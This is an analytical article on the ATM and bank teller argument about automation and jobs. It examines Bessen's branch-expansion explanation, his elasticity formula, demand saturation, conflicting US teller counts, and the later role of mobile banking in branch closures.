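# The ATM and bank teller argument about automation and jobs

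## Bessen's account and the economics behind it

The ATM and bank teller argument is a claim about what happens to an occupation when machines take over part of its work. US banks began installing automated teller machines (ATMs), which dispense cash and take deposits, around 1970 and had about 400,000 of them by the 2010s. The number of tellers, the branch employees who handled those transactions, did not fall as the machines spread. The economist James Bessen, of Boston University School of Law, explained in 2015 that ATMs made a branch cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the new branches needed tellers too. The case has since become a common example in debates about automation, lately about artificial intelligence, even though teller jobs have fallen since about 2010.

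Timothy Taylor, who writes the economics blog Conversable Economist, describes the old-style teller as someone who put cheques in one drawer and handed out cash from another. A machine could do that work. Chemical Bank installed the first ATM in the United States at a Long Island branch in 1969, and after a slow start the number of ATMs rose steeply from the mid-1990s. Staff still talked small-business owners through loans and sorted out customers' financial problems, which the machines could not do. Economists call this task automation, meaning that a machine does some of the tasks in a job and people keep the rest.

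### Origin of the example

President Barack Obama brought the example into public argument. In an interview with NBC's Ann Curry on 14 June 2011, when unemployment was 9.1 per cent, he said that "businesses have learned to become much more efficient with a lot fewer workers", citing bank customers who use ATMs instead of tellers and air passengers who check in at kiosks. The Washington Examiner's *Obama: ATMs to Blame for Bad Economy* (2011) called this an odd explanation. A writer at National Review granted that the idea had some merit but did not see how anyone could blame ATMs, which had also made work for technicians.

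The most direct reply came from *Overdrawn at the Ideas ATM*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, which noted that banks added 42,000 teller jobs between 1985 and 2002 even as some 300,000 new machines were installed. It also cited an official projection of about 40,000 more teller jobs by 2018, which turned out badly wrong. *ATMs and unemployment* (2011), a post on the Australian blog Club Troppo, still defended Obama's wider point, arguing that workers without the right skills end up competing for unskilled jobs at falling wages, whatever happens to total employment.

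Bessen's explanation appeared four years later, in his book *Learning by Doing* (pages 107 to 109) and in *Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. *Toil and Technology* argued against a much-quoted estimate by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne that 47 per cent of US employment was in occupations at high risk of automation. Bessen objected that a computer's ability to perform some of a job's tasks does not determine what happens to the job, and he used tellers as his main example.

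That summer the labour economist David Autor retold the story in an academic journal article, *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (Autor, 2015). He credited Bessen and kept his explanation, but added that bank deregulation had also encouraged the growth in branches. Until the 1980s and 1990s, many states restricted where banks could open them. Taylor had made the same addition in March, when he first wrote about Bessen's article. This matters because a bank that opened a branch when the law first permitted it might have opened it even without ATMs.

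### Cheaper branches and more valuable tellers

Bessen's account has two parts, the first of which concerns the number of branches. Once customers could withdraw cash from a machine, each branch needed fewer tellers. In the average urban market, the number of tellers per branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. Wages are a large part of a branch's costs, so branches became cheaper to run, and locations that would previously have lost money could now cover their costs. Banks opened more branches to compete for market share. The number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent, and each new branch hired tellers, though fewer than it would have in 1988.

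The other part of the account is that, as tellers handled less cash, banks came to use them as members of what Bessen calls the "relationship banking team". A teller who knows a customer can interest them in products with high profit margins, such as the credit cards, loans and investments that Autor lists. Small businesses in particular have needs that a cash machine does not meet. On this account, an hour of a teller's time became worth more to the bank because the routine work had gone.

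Autor connects this to economist Michael Kremer's 1993 model, named after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In Kremer's model, a product fails if any step in making it fails, so an improvement in one step is worth more when the other steps are reliable. Suppose a bank completes a loan only if both the paperwork and the conversation with the customer go right. If the paperwork goes right half the time, raising the success rate of the conversation from 80 to 90 per cent raises completed loans from 40 to 45 per cent. With flawless paperwork, the same improvement raises them from 80 to 90 per cent, twice the gain.

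This reasoning explains better work more readily than more jobs. If tellers' remaining tasks became more valuable, we might expect their pay to have risen, but Bessen's article has wage evidence for nineteenth-century weavers and none for tellers. Pay might have stayed flat anyway because, as Autor points out, new entrants hold wages down when many people can do the newly valuable work. He also notes that a teller who can count currency but cannot sell is unlikely to do well at a modern bank. The number of tellers could therefore have held steady even if many of those who had the job when ATMs arrived fared badly.

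### What the branch figures imply

The source of the 20-to-13 figure is open to doubt, but if it is right, urban branches had about 7 per cent fewer tellers in total in 2004 than in 1988. Tellers per branch fell to 65 per cent of their earlier level while the number of branches rose by 43 per cent, and 0.65 × 1.43 = 0.93. Banks would have needed 54 per cent more branches to keep the total level (20 ÷ 13 = 1.54).

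The 7 per cent loss is small compared with the 35 per cent that would have followed if banks had opened no new branches. The figures are consistent with Bessen's statement that teller jobs "did not disappear", but they do not show growth. The gain from relationship banking cannot be added to them, because the 13 tellers in a 2004 branch already include any staff the bank kept on for selling and advice.

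Bessen does also claim that teller jobs grew, but on other evidence. A chart in *Toil and Technology* shows no fall in national teller employment as ATMs spread. In a working paper that November, *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, Bessen (2015) used census data to calculate that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers (total hours worked divided by the hours of one full-time worker) had grown by 2.0 per cent a year since 2000. Autor describes a more modest rise, from about 500,000 tellers in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, slow enough that tellers shrank as a share of all US workers. These claims depend on the national data, which include rural branches and cover different years.

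Deregulation is a bigger problem for this arithmetic than any of these points. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the 43 per cent growth in urban branches would have come from looser branching laws alone, and the other half came from ATMs. ATMs alone would then have cut the number of tellers in urban branches by about a fifth, to 0.65 × 1.215 = 0.79 of its former level.

### A formula for when automation adds jobs

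In the November working paper, Bessen generalizes the reasoning by treating an occupation as a bundle of tasks. The time a worker needs to deliver one unit of service is the sum of the times for each task. Automation shrinks one of those times, perhaps to zero, and leaves the others unchanged. If cash handling took up 7 of every 20 teller hours in a branch, removing it would leave 13 hours of work for the same amount of service, so each hour would support 54 per cent more service than before.

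He then supposes that firms combine the services of several occupations, that competition forces prices down to costs, and that wages stay put. Under those assumptions, when the productivity of one occupation rises by 1 per cent, employment in that occupation changes by this percentage:

(σ − 1) + S(ε − σ)

S is the occupation's share of the wage bill. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily employers replace one occupation's work with another's when relative costs change.

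Bessen's formula combines three effects of a 1 per cent gain in tellers' productivity. The final product becomes S per cent cheaper, because tellers are only part of the cost, and customers buy εS per cent more. Employers also shift work from other staff to tellers, because teller services have become relatively cheap, and this adds σ(1 − S) per cent to demand for those services. But each unit of service now needs 1 per cent less teller labour, so teller employment changes by εS + σ(1 − S) − 1 per cent.

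If tellers are the entire wage bill (S = 1), the σ terms cancel and the effect is ε − 1. Jobs then grow only if ε exceeds 1, meaning that a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by more than 1 per cent. People usually have this condition in mind when they say that automation creates jobs where demand is elastic.

It is too generous for most occupations. Let σ = 0, so that a branch needs tellers, managers and loan officers in fixed proportions and none can do another's work. The effect becomes εS − 1, and jobs grow only if ε exceeds 1/S. With an illustrative S of 0.3, demand would have to rise by more than 3.3 per cent for every 1 per cent cut in price. If tellers are a small part of the cost of banking, a machine that saves their time lowers its price only slightly, so customers must respond strongly for teller jobs to grow. Easier substitution lowers the threshold, which with S still at 0.3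 falls to about 2.2 when σ is 0.5 and to 1 when σ is 1. At a σ of 1.5, tellers gain jobs however demand responds to price, because they take over so much of their colleagues' work.

Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, a revision of the same paper, says in a parenthesis that demand for branches "was elastic", and he repeated the point in a summary for general readers, *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job*. In his own branch figures, each 1 per cent gain in tellers' productivity between 1988 and 2004 went with roughly 0.83 per cent more branches. If ATMs caused all of that growth, σ was 0 and S was 0.3, the implied ε is about 2.8, which is elastic but below the 3.3 needed to keep the number of tellers level.

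The values of S and σ here are invented, and the formula only roughly describes a bank. Banks open branches to attract deposits and sell services, and customers don't buy the branches, so ε has to represent how readily a bank opens branches as they get cheaper. The formula also assumes that wages are the only cost. Including rent and the price of ATMs would make tellers a smaller share of total costs and raise the threshold.

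The 2016 revision divides the last term of the formula by ε. The term then measures the extra output a firm would get from more productive tellers with its staffing unchanged (S per cent), whereas in the 2015 version it measures the extra sales that follow a price cut (εS per cent). Under the 2016 formula, an occupation with σ = 0 could never gain jobs from its own automation, however elastic demand was, which is hard to reconcile with the story about branches. The 2015 version follows from the assumptions of competition and fixed wages, and the 1/S threshold holds only in that version.

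### Whether tellers are typical

Bessen and Autor disagree about how widely the ATM example applies. Bessen writes that it "may be more a representative example than an exception". He also cites barcode scanners, which cut cashiers' checkout times by 18 to 19 per cent, yet full-time-equivalent cashier jobs grew by 2.1 per cent a year from 1980 to 2013. Paralegal jobs, he adds, grew after software began searching legal documents. Autor warns that the teller story "should not be taken as paradigmatic", since technological change does not always increase employment and can leave some people worse off.

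To support the broader claim, Bessen analysed data on 317 US occupations between 1980 and 2013, using the share of workers who used a computer as a stand-in for automation. At the average level of computer use, an occupation's employment grew about 0.9 per cent a year faster than it would have with no computers. In the 2016 revision, the figure is 1.7 per cent. Occupations also grew more slowly when other workers in their industry used computers, which left a net effect of −0.07 per cent a year in the original and 0.45 per cent in the revision. Bessen cautions that the association need not be causal.

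These results support Bessen's narrower claim that occupations that used computers did not generally shrink. They lend less support to the teller story. Much of the growth came from occupations taking over work from others, as when graphic designers with desktop publishing software took over the work of typesetters. Tellers are instead supposed to have kept their jobs because customers and banks wanted more branches. An average across hundreds of occupations cannot confirm that this happened in banking.

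### Weaving and the saturation of demand

If the outcome depends on ε, it matters whether ε stays the same, and Bessen's favourite historical case suggests that it does not. During the nineteenth century, power looms and later improvements automated 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, reducing it from fifty minutes to one. The number of weavers could therefore grow only if output rose more than fiftyfold. Output did rise that much, because cloth became cheap and people bought far more of it, and US weaving jobs increased into the 1920s. After that, further improvements in the machinery brought stable employment and then decline. Production jobs in cotton and synthetic cloth-making fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, and imports caused some of the later losses.

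Economists call the turning point demand saturation. After it, lower prices bring little extra buying. Bessen uses clothing as an example in *Automation and jobs*, a column for general readers. In the early nineteenth century the average adult had one set of clothing, so people bought much more cloth when its price fell. By the middle of the twentieth century most people had full closets, and cheaper cloth went into curtains and upholstery.

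Bessen (2019) sets out the formal version in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, a chapter that first circulated in 2018. He imagines a consumer who has many possible uses for cloth, each worth a different amount, and who buys cloth for every use worth more than the price. A price cut adds many uses when cloth is expensive, because most are still unmet, but few when it is already cheap. He treats labour as the only input, which is the case S = 1, so employment grows while ε is above 1 and shrinks once it drops below. He proves that, for several common distributions of the values of uses, ε must pass through 1 as the price falls.

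The exponential distribution gives the simplest illustration, because the price elasticity of demand, ε, is then proportional to price. If ε starts at 4 and wages stay constant, employment grows fivefold as productivity doubles twice, the price falls to a quarter of its starting level and ε drops to 1. A third doubling then cuts employment by 18 per cent, even though the technology has improved at the same pace throughout.

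Bessen estimated ε at the beginning and end of long runs of data on US cotton textiles, steel and cars. He calls the results very rough.

| Industry | Early estimate of ε | Late estimate of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold over the nineteenth century while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, as one would expect if ε were well above 1. Bessen's fitted model tracks demand closely in all three industries, explaining at least 98 per cent of the variation. This close fit gives the model only limited support, because consumption and productivity both trended over many decades and a flexible curve will fit such data well. The curve he chose (a lognormal) also forces ε to decline as prices fall, so the data determined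 only how fast it declined and when it crossed 1. The rise and fall of employment in these industries does not depend on the curve, however, and the pace of automation does not easily explain it. Productivity in textiles and steel grew about as fast when jobs were increasing as when they were disappearing.

If demand for manufactured goods is closer to saturation than demand for services, computers should have eliminated more jobs in manufacturing than elsewhere. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017), a draft of the full study, also tested this prediction on later decades and found support for it. From 1984 to 2007, computer use was associated with job losses in manufacturing and a weak increase in employment in other industries. The published version, *Automation and jobs* (Bessen, 2019), keeps the central conclusion that automation first added jobs in textiles, steel and cars because demand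 was elastic, and later removed them as demand became saturated.

None of these papers estimates an elasticity for bank branches. Bessen names financial services among the markets where demand might be highly elastic for now and later saturate, which is one reason he limits his outlook to ten or twenty years. The other is that his analysis applies only while people still do some of the tasks. Once a machine does the whole job, extra demand for the product creates no work for the occupation, however large ε is. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found that only elevator operator had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

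## National counts of tellers, branches and ATMs

Published counts of US bank tellers in 2010 differ by almost a factor of two. The blogger David Oks gives 332,000 in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). A University of Michigan case study, *The Automated Teller Machine (ATM)* (Lewis, 2026), gives about 600,000, up from just under 300,000 in 1970. Most of the gap comes from differences in who counts as a teller, so a trend is meaningful only within a single series.

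### Three ways of counting tellers

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) surveys employers about how many people they have in each occupation, including tellers (occupation 43-3071). The survey counts each job once, whether it is part-time or full-time. The BLS (2003) put the number of teller jobs at 538,890 in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2003*.

Oks's lower figures match *Employed full time*, a table on FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The table excludes part-time tellers and comes from the Current Population Survey, which interviews about 60,000 households on their work. A sample of that size contains few tellers, and the estimates fluctuate, from 235,000 in 2016 to 209,000 in 2017 and 240,000 in 2018.

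Bessen calculated full-time equivalents from the census and the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's yearly household survey, counting every 2,080 hours of work in a year as one teller. Two half-time tellers therefore count as two jobs in the employer survey and one full-time equivalent in Bessen's series, while Oks's series doesn't count them. The chart in Bessen's magazine article is harder to interpret because Bessen lists both census data and the BLS employer survey as sources. Some of the movement in its teller line could come from the change of source.

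Part-time work explains only some of the gap between the employer and household figures. An older edition of *Tellers*, a Bureau of Labor Statistics occupational handbook entry, reports 560,000 teller jobs in 2010, with about 27 per cent of tellers working part-time. That would leave about 409,000 full-time tellers, 77,000 more than Oks's figure. Some people may hold two teller jobs, and some whom banks count as tellers may describe their job differently to an interviewer.

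The table below lists each series separately, with the year in brackets where it differs from the row. The 1972 and 1980 teller counts, from *Occupational winners and losers* (Leon, 1982), use the household survey but include part-time tellers. The 2025 employer figure is a closely related estimate from the current edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*. The ATM counts come from the economics blog Econlife (2015) for 1985 and 2002, Bessen for 2015, and an undated Brookings article, *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker*, for the latest number. The counts of commercial bank offices (headquarters plus branches) are from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

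| Period | Household survey, all tellers | Household survey, full-time only | Employer survey | ATMs | Commercial bank offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1970 | 288,000 (1972) | – | – | first one in 1969 | – |
| About 1985 | 531,000 (1980) | – | – | 60,000 | 57,227 (1984) |
| 2000 | – | 274,000 | 538,890 (2003) | 352,000 (2002) | – |
| 2010 | – | 332,000 | 544,150 (2011) | – | 90,117 (2008) |
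| 2016 | – | 235,000 | – | over 400,000 (2015) | 83,714 (2019) |
| 2022 | – | 164,000 | 340,820 (2023) | – | – |
| Latest | – | 183,000 (2025) | 339,200 (2025) | over 500,000 (undated) | – |

### Growth before ATMs were common

Most of the growth in teller jobs came in the 1970s. Between 1972 and 1980 the number of tellers rose by 84 per cent while total employment rose by 19 per cent. Leon, a BLS economist, compared about 235 occupations and found that tellers were one of only four in the top twenty for both workers added and rate of growth.

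ATMs could not have had much to do with this. According to Oks, there were 31 machines per million Americans in 1975, or fewer than 7,000 nationwide. *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (Craig, 1997), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, puts the number of ATM transactions that year at under 10 million, or about one for every twenty people. The number rose to 3.5 billion by 1985 and 10 billion by 1995.

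Growth in teller jobs nearly stopped once people were using ATMs. The blog Econlife reports that the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of ATMs rose almost sixfold. It does not name the data series it used for tellers, and its gain of 27,000 differs from the 42,000 that the Competitive Enterprise Institute gave for the same years, but both gains are small. Econlife's figures amount to growth of 0.3 per cent a year, compared with nearly 8 per cent a year in the 1970s. Autor's figures for 1980 to 2010 show the same rate.

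Tellers' share of the workforce also changed direction around 1980. Leon's figures imply a rise from 3.5 tellers per thousand workers in 1972 to 5.5 in 1980. Oks writes that tellers became a smaller share of employment as ATMs spread. This fits Autor's account of the years after 1980, but not the 1970s.

The number of tellers stayed flat while the number of ATMs rose sixfold, so it is misleading to say that teller jobs doubled alongside the ATM, as a reader might conclude from Lewis's figures. The flat count still supports Bessen's claim that the jobs did not disappear, and it still needs explaining.

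### Bank job losses in the 1990s

The small net gain between 1985 and 2002 may reflect both a rise and a fall. In a footnote to the November 2015 paper, Bessen writes that total bank employment rose sharply from the 1970s to the early 1980s, partly because of deregulation. It then fell during the savings and loan crisis (a wave of failures among savings associations known as thrifts) and through the 1990s, and later recovered. ATMs spread quickly while bank employment fell. There were about 100,000 ATMs in 1990, according to Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015), and 352,000 by 2002.

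Government economists at the time suspected that ATMs were eliminating jobs. *Commercial banking transformed by computer technology* (Morisi, 1996), an article in the BLS's journal, described an industry managing growing assets with fewer workers. Morisi thought bank failures and mergers had contributed to the decline in jobs and that ATMs "may have contributed as well".

Bank employment peaked at 1.5 million in 1989 and had fallen by more than 6 per cent by 1996. Craig ruled out weaker demand for banking as the cause, because bank assets grew by 15 per cent in real terms between 1988 and 1995. Mergers explained little of the decline, since an acquisition reduced employment by only 1 or 2 per cent when bank size and other factors were held constant. Craig therefore attributed the decline to machines replacing labour. ATMs were the most dramatic example, but the article also described cheque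 scanners, bookkeeping software and formulas for approving loans. However, the abstract of Craig's fuller study, *The long-run demand for labor in the banking industry* (1997), limits this explanation to large banks.

Despite its title, Craig's article has no separate count of tellers. The 1.5 million includes loan officers, programmers and back-office clerks, and banks could have cut those jobs while keeping their tellers. Still, if ATMs led banks to open enough new branches in the 1990s to protect teller jobs, this happened while the industry as a whole was shrinking.

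### Recovery after 2000

Teller numbers grew in the early 2000s. The employer survey's count rose by 13 per cent in four years, to 607,960 in May 2007 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, 2007). The household survey's count of full-time tellers rose by a quarter, from 274,000 in 2000 to 342,000 in 2007.

These years fit Bessen's estimate that full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2.0 per cent a year "since 2000", but that rate depends heavily on the dates. Bank employment had fallen in the decade before 2000, so part of the growth may have been recovery. The end date matters more, and Bessen gives none for tellers, though similar comparisons in the paper run to 2013. The household count of full-time tellers grew by 1.9 per cent a year from 2000 to 2010, close to Bessen's rate, but by 2013 it had dropped to 265,000, below its level in 2000. Bessen's series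 includes part-time hours and may have started to fall later, but the growth he reported in 2015 had probably ended several years earlier.

### The decline in teller jobs

The decline begins at different times in the two BLS surveys. The employer count was already a tenth below its 2007 level in *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2011). The full-time household count barely changed between 2007 and 2010, then fell from 332,000 to 283,000 in a single year.

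The counts are much closer on the size of the decline. The employer count fell by 37 per cent between 2011 and 2023, and the full-time household count by 39 per cent between 2014 and 2024. The American Community Survey figures in Data USA's *Tellers*, which include part-time workers, fell by 38 per cent, from 397,607 in 2014 to 248,195 in 2024.

Much of the loss came between 2010 and 2013, when the full-time count fell by a fifth, and between 2019 and 2021, during the pandemic, when it fell by 28 per cent. It has since risen, from 163,000 in 2023 to 183,000 in 2025. The employer survey figure for May 2023 has a standard error of 2.1 per cent, or about 7,000 jobs, so the BLS's slightly lower number for 2025 is not evidence of a further fall. Teller employment may have levelled off for now.

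The BLS expects the decline to resume. The current edition of *Tellers*, updated in August 2026, projects 294,500 jobs in 2035, 13 per cent fewer than in 2025, while employment in all occupations grows by 3 per cent. Banks would still have about 26,800 openings a year, all to replace people who leave. But forecasts for this occupation have a poor record. The older edition of *Tellers* projected 1 per cent growth between 2010 and 2020. In 1997, analysts cited by Craig expected banks to cut another fifth of their total staff by the end of the next decade, but teller numbers then rose.

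Median teller pay rose 79 per cent, from $24,100 in 2010 to $43,030 in May 2025, while the number of teller jobs fell. Consumer prices rose by a little under half over the same period. The median for all workers in May 2025 was $50,980. The rise in teller pay is consistent with Bessen's view that the remaining tellers do more valuable work, but banks may also have had to match rising pay in other jobs open to people without a degree.

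### The peak and decline of branches

The number of commercial bank offices rose by 57 per cent between 1984 and 2008, when it peaked at 90,117. The Cato Institute puts the 2019 figure at 83,714, a fall of only 7 per cent. The household-survey count of full-time tellers fell by 29 per cent over the same eleven years, so most of the early job losses came from banks employing fewer tellers per branch. Branch closures have since become a more important cause of job losses. Oks writes that branches per head have fallen by nearly 30 per cent since 2009, which implies roughly 70,000 offices today.

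Counts of commercial bank offices also overstate growth in the number of places where tellers worked, because thrifts employed tellers too. Between 1988 and 1996 bank offices rose from 63,167 to 71,137, but thrift offices fell from 22,743 to 10,241, according to *Do More Banking Offices Mean More Banking Services?* (Osterberg and Sterk, 1997). The combined national total therefore fell by 5 per cent during the first half of the period, 1988 to 2004, for which Bessen reports 43 per cent growth in urban branches.

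The same totals cast doubt on Bessen's figure of 20 tellers per urban branch in 1988. At 20 per branch, the country's roughly 500,000 tellers would all have worked in 25,000 offices, leaving none for the other 61,000 bank and thrift offices. Radecki (1997), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, assumed that a typical traditional branch had twelve full-time-equivalent employees of all kinds. Bessen's figure may describe unusually large branches or include other staff. The proportional fall from 20 to 13 could still be about right even if both numbers are too high.

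### Tellers today and around 1970

Vice President J. D. Vance has said that the United States has more tellers now than when the ATM was created. Oks replies that it has far fewer. The BLS's count of 339,200 jobs in 2025 is 18 per cent higher than Leon's count of 288,000 tellers in 1972, while the full-time count of 183,000 is 36 per cent lower. Neither comparison is valid, because the counts being compared define a teller differently.

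Counted on the same basis, tellers are probably somewhat fewer now than in the early 1970s. If 27 per cent of tellers still work part-time, 183,000 full-time tellers imply about 250,000 in total, 13 per cent below the 1972 household count. The census figures also show a fall, from just under 300,000 in 1970 to 248,195 in 2024, if Lewis's number for 1970 comes from the census data in Bessen's chart. The employer survey figures start too late for this comparison. Oks's "far fewer" describes the change since 2010 better than the change since 1970.

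The decline in tellers is much clearer relative to the size of the workforce. There were 3.5 tellers per thousand workers in 1972, and state figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics imply a national average of about 2.2 per thousand jobs in May 2023.

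## Studies of why branches multiplied and then closed

Bessen's explanation requires that ATMs led banks to open branches they would not otherwise have opened. The simultaneous growth of ATMs and branches doesn't establish this, because the US population and its income were also growing, and states were lifting their limits on branching. Hannan and Hanweck (2008) tried to separate some of these influences in *Recent Trends in the Number and Size of Bank Branches*, a Federal Reserve working paper that used data on more than 2,000 local markets from 1988 to 2004.

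### Why branches multiplied

Hannan and Hanweck gave each market its own baseline (a market fixed effect), which removes the influence of anything constant about a place, such as its geography. They also allowed for a national shift in each year (a year fixed effect), which removes anything that affected all markets equally, such as a change in federal law. They could then compare changes across markets, for example by testing whether branches multiplied faster than average in cities where income grew faster than average.

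The McFadden Act of 1927 let states regulate where national banks opened branches, according to the Cato Institute. After a state allowed branching anywhere within its borders, its urban markets had about 10 per cent more branches than they would have had otherwise, and its rural markets about 5 per cent more. In Illinois, which had been especially restrictive, the number of banking offices grew by about 66 per cent between 1994 and 2006, compared with 27 per cent for commercial banks nationally.

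Customer demand mattered at least as much. In urban markets, a 10 per cent larger population was associated with 7 per cent more branches, and 10 per cent higher income per head with about 6 per cent more. The number of branches also grew faster where traffic got worse, which is consistent with people becoming less willing to cross town to a bank. It grew more slowly where a few banks held most of the deposits.

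All these estimates count banks and thrifts together. Commercial banks acquired or replaced many thrift branches during the period, so the combined count grew much less than the count of commercial bank branches alone.

| Growth in branches, 1988–2006 | Commercial banks only | Commercial banks and thrifts |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 39% | 12% |
| Urban markets | 43% | 13% |
| Rural markets | 27% | 10% |

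Much of the 43 per cent growth that Bessen cites therefore created no new places for tellers to work.

Rising population and income could account for all of the remaining growth. Between 1988 and 2005 the US population grew by 21 per cent and real disposable income by nearly 66 per cent, so income per head rose by about 37 per cent. Applying the urban estimates to these national figures gives 1.21^0.7 × 1.37^0.6 = 1.38, or 38 per cent more branches, before any allowance for deregulation. The actual urban increase was 13 per cent. This is a rough calculation, since estimates based on differences between markets may not hold for the whole country. The growth in branches can be explained without ATMs, though ATMs may have added branches while thrift failures and other changes removed more.

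Hannan and Hanweck could not measure the effect of ATMs because they had no count of machines in each market, and the year fixed effects absorb the national spread of ATMs along with every other nationwide change. They still thought technology, including ATMs, was the main reason branches came to have fewer employees.

One of Hannan and Hanweck's results does fit Bessen's account. Branches shrank most in the markets where their number grew most, and Hannan and Hanweck suggest that banks may have wanted more branches once each needed fewer staff. They also suggest that new branches may have been smaller than old ones. Banks were opening very small branches in supermarkets at the time, which would produce the same pattern even if ATMs had no effect on the number of branches. Hannan and Hanweck make no claim about which change caused the other.

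### Employees, not tellers

The same paper casts doubt on the best-known numbers in the teller story. Hannan and Hanweck estimated that a commercial bank branch in the average urban market had about 20 employees in 1988, 16 in 1994 and a little over 13 in 2004. Bessen gives 20 for 1988 and 13 for 2004, also for "the average urban market", but calls them tellers. Both sources also give the same growth in urban branches, 43 per cent. Bessen's article states no source for these figures. The match seems unlikely to be a coincidence, but it does not prove that he took them from Hannan and Hanweck.

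The figures of 20 and 13 are estimates, and they include everyone who works at the branch, such as managers and loan officers. The Census Bureau publishes the number of bank establishments in each size class, such as 10 to 19 employees or 20 to 49. Hannan and Hanweck assigned every establishment the midpoint of its class and left out those with more than 100 employees, which were probably not ordinary branches. They therefore counted a branch with 20 employees as having about 35, and one with 19 as having about 15. They call the calculations rough.

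Without these figures, Bessen's article gives no evidence that a typical branch came to need a third fewer tellers. If a branch of 20 people had ten tellers and lost seven staff, the number of tellers could have fallen by 70 per cent or not at all. The earlier calculation that urban branches lost 7 per cent of their tellers now applies to all employees of urban commercial bank branches. It also mixes periods, because the staffing figures end in 2004 and the 43 per cent growth in branches runs to 2006. Using the 13 per cent growth for banks and thrifts together would not fix the calculation, because thrift branches were smaller to begin with and hardly shrank, from about 13 employees to about 12.

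Judging by national totals, the number of tellers per branch may have changed little. In 1988, the country had roughly 500,000 tellers and 86,000 bank and thrift offices, or just under six tellers per office. About 540,000 tellers in 2003 and 96,000 offices in 2006 give nearly the same ratio. The two teller counts come from different sources and include credit union tellers, while the office totals exclude credit unions, so the true ratio for banks could have fallen. Each office also served more people by the end, and might have needed more tellers without ATMs. Still, if the ratio is roughly right, most of the jobs that left branches belonged to other staff.

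Bessen's main observation, that teller jobs did not disappear as ATMs spread, does not depend on the staffing figures. But his explanation loses much of its support, because it relied on a large rise in the number of branches offsetting a large fall in tellers per branch.

### The lack of direct evidence on ATMs

No study, in the US or abroad, appears to isolate the effect of ATMs on the total number of teller jobs. Such a study would have to compare places where ATMs spread at different times for reasons unrelated to the demand for branches. This would be hard in the US because, as Oks points out, ATMs did not legally count as branches, so banks could install them where interstate branching laws barred them from opening branches. A state's laws might therefore explain why it had both many ATMs and few branches.

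Some evidence supports the first step in Bessen's argument, that ATMs made routine transactions cheaper. Oks reports that a transaction cost a bank 27 cents at an ATM and $1.07 with a teller. That difference gave banks a reason to move transactions to machines, but it doesn't show whether they spent the savings on new branches.

What happened to tellers may also have depended on the bank. *It's Not Just the ATMs*, a study of jobs and pay at two American banks, found that the banks used new technology differently in their lower-skilled jobs, with different results for tellers. It concluded that technology made it possible to reorganize the work, but that managers' strategies determined the effect on jobs and earnings. Two banks are too few to generalize from, but the finding is a reason to doubt that ATMs had the same effect on teller jobs at every bank.

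Making branches cheaper to run evidently does not always lead to more of them. In Britain, where engineers developed some of the first ATMs in the 1960s, the number of bank and building society branches fell from 20,583 in 1988 to 11,026 in 2000 and 9,309 in 2010, according to *Trends in Banking 2017 and onwards* (2017). Part of the fall could reflect a change in what the figures include, since a third of the branches disappear between 1995 and 2000. The paper attributes the shrinking networks to cost cutting, mergers, new competitors and other ways of reaching a bank.

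### The mobile banking explanation

The number of bank branches in the United States peaked between 2008 and 2010, depending on the count, and then declined. Oks attributes the decline, and most of the loss of teller jobs, to the smartphone. ATMs took over part of tellers' work, but as long as customers kept coming to the branch, banks could use tellers to sell them other services. With mobile banking, customers could check a balance, move money or deposit a cheque without visiting a branch.

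In Bessen's formula, demand changes only when the price does. But a banking app reduces the number of visits people want to make even if the cost of a branch stays the same, so demand can fall no matter how elastic it is.

The main evidence for this account is the timing. Apple released the iPhone in 2007, banks were promoting their apps by the early 2010s, and the number of full-time tellers began to fall after 2010. Oks also says that most of the decline in branches took place in wealthier areas, where people adopted digital banking first. Bank of America closed about 40 per cent of its branches between 2008 and 2025, and its chief executive called the iPhone a "game changer". The bank's workforce fell from 288,000 in 2010 to 204,000 in 2018, but those figures cover all employees, so we can't tell from them how many tellers left.

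According to national counts, banks cut tellers much faster than they closed branches until 2019, which does not fit Oks's claim that the teller disappeared as the branch did. If phones caused the early job losses, they did so mostly by reducing the work at branches that stayed open.

### Online banking and changes in the law

Online banking does not fit this explanation well, because it also let people bank from home and spread much earlier. *The Branch Puzzle* (Anenberg, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances to examine why people still visited branches. The share of households using online banking rose from 4 per cent in 1995 to 64 per cent in 2013, and the number of branches grew for most of that time.

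In 2016, about 84 per cent of households with a bank account had visited a branch of their main bank in the past year, and almost all of them had gone for something other than the ATM. Among households with checking accounts, online banking users were only 2 percentage points less likely than non-users to have visited. The gap was 12 points for savings accounts, but 70 per cent of online users had gone to a branch.

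Most households still visited a branch in 2016, nine years after the iPhone appeared, which also counts against the strongest version of the mobile banking explanation, that customers no longer had any real reason to visit. But the survey recorded only whether a household had visited within the year. A family that went every week in 2005 and once in 2016 would count as a visitor both times, despite giving tellers far less work in 2016. The results are therefore compatible with a large fall in visits, which would help explain why banks cut tellers before they closed many branches.

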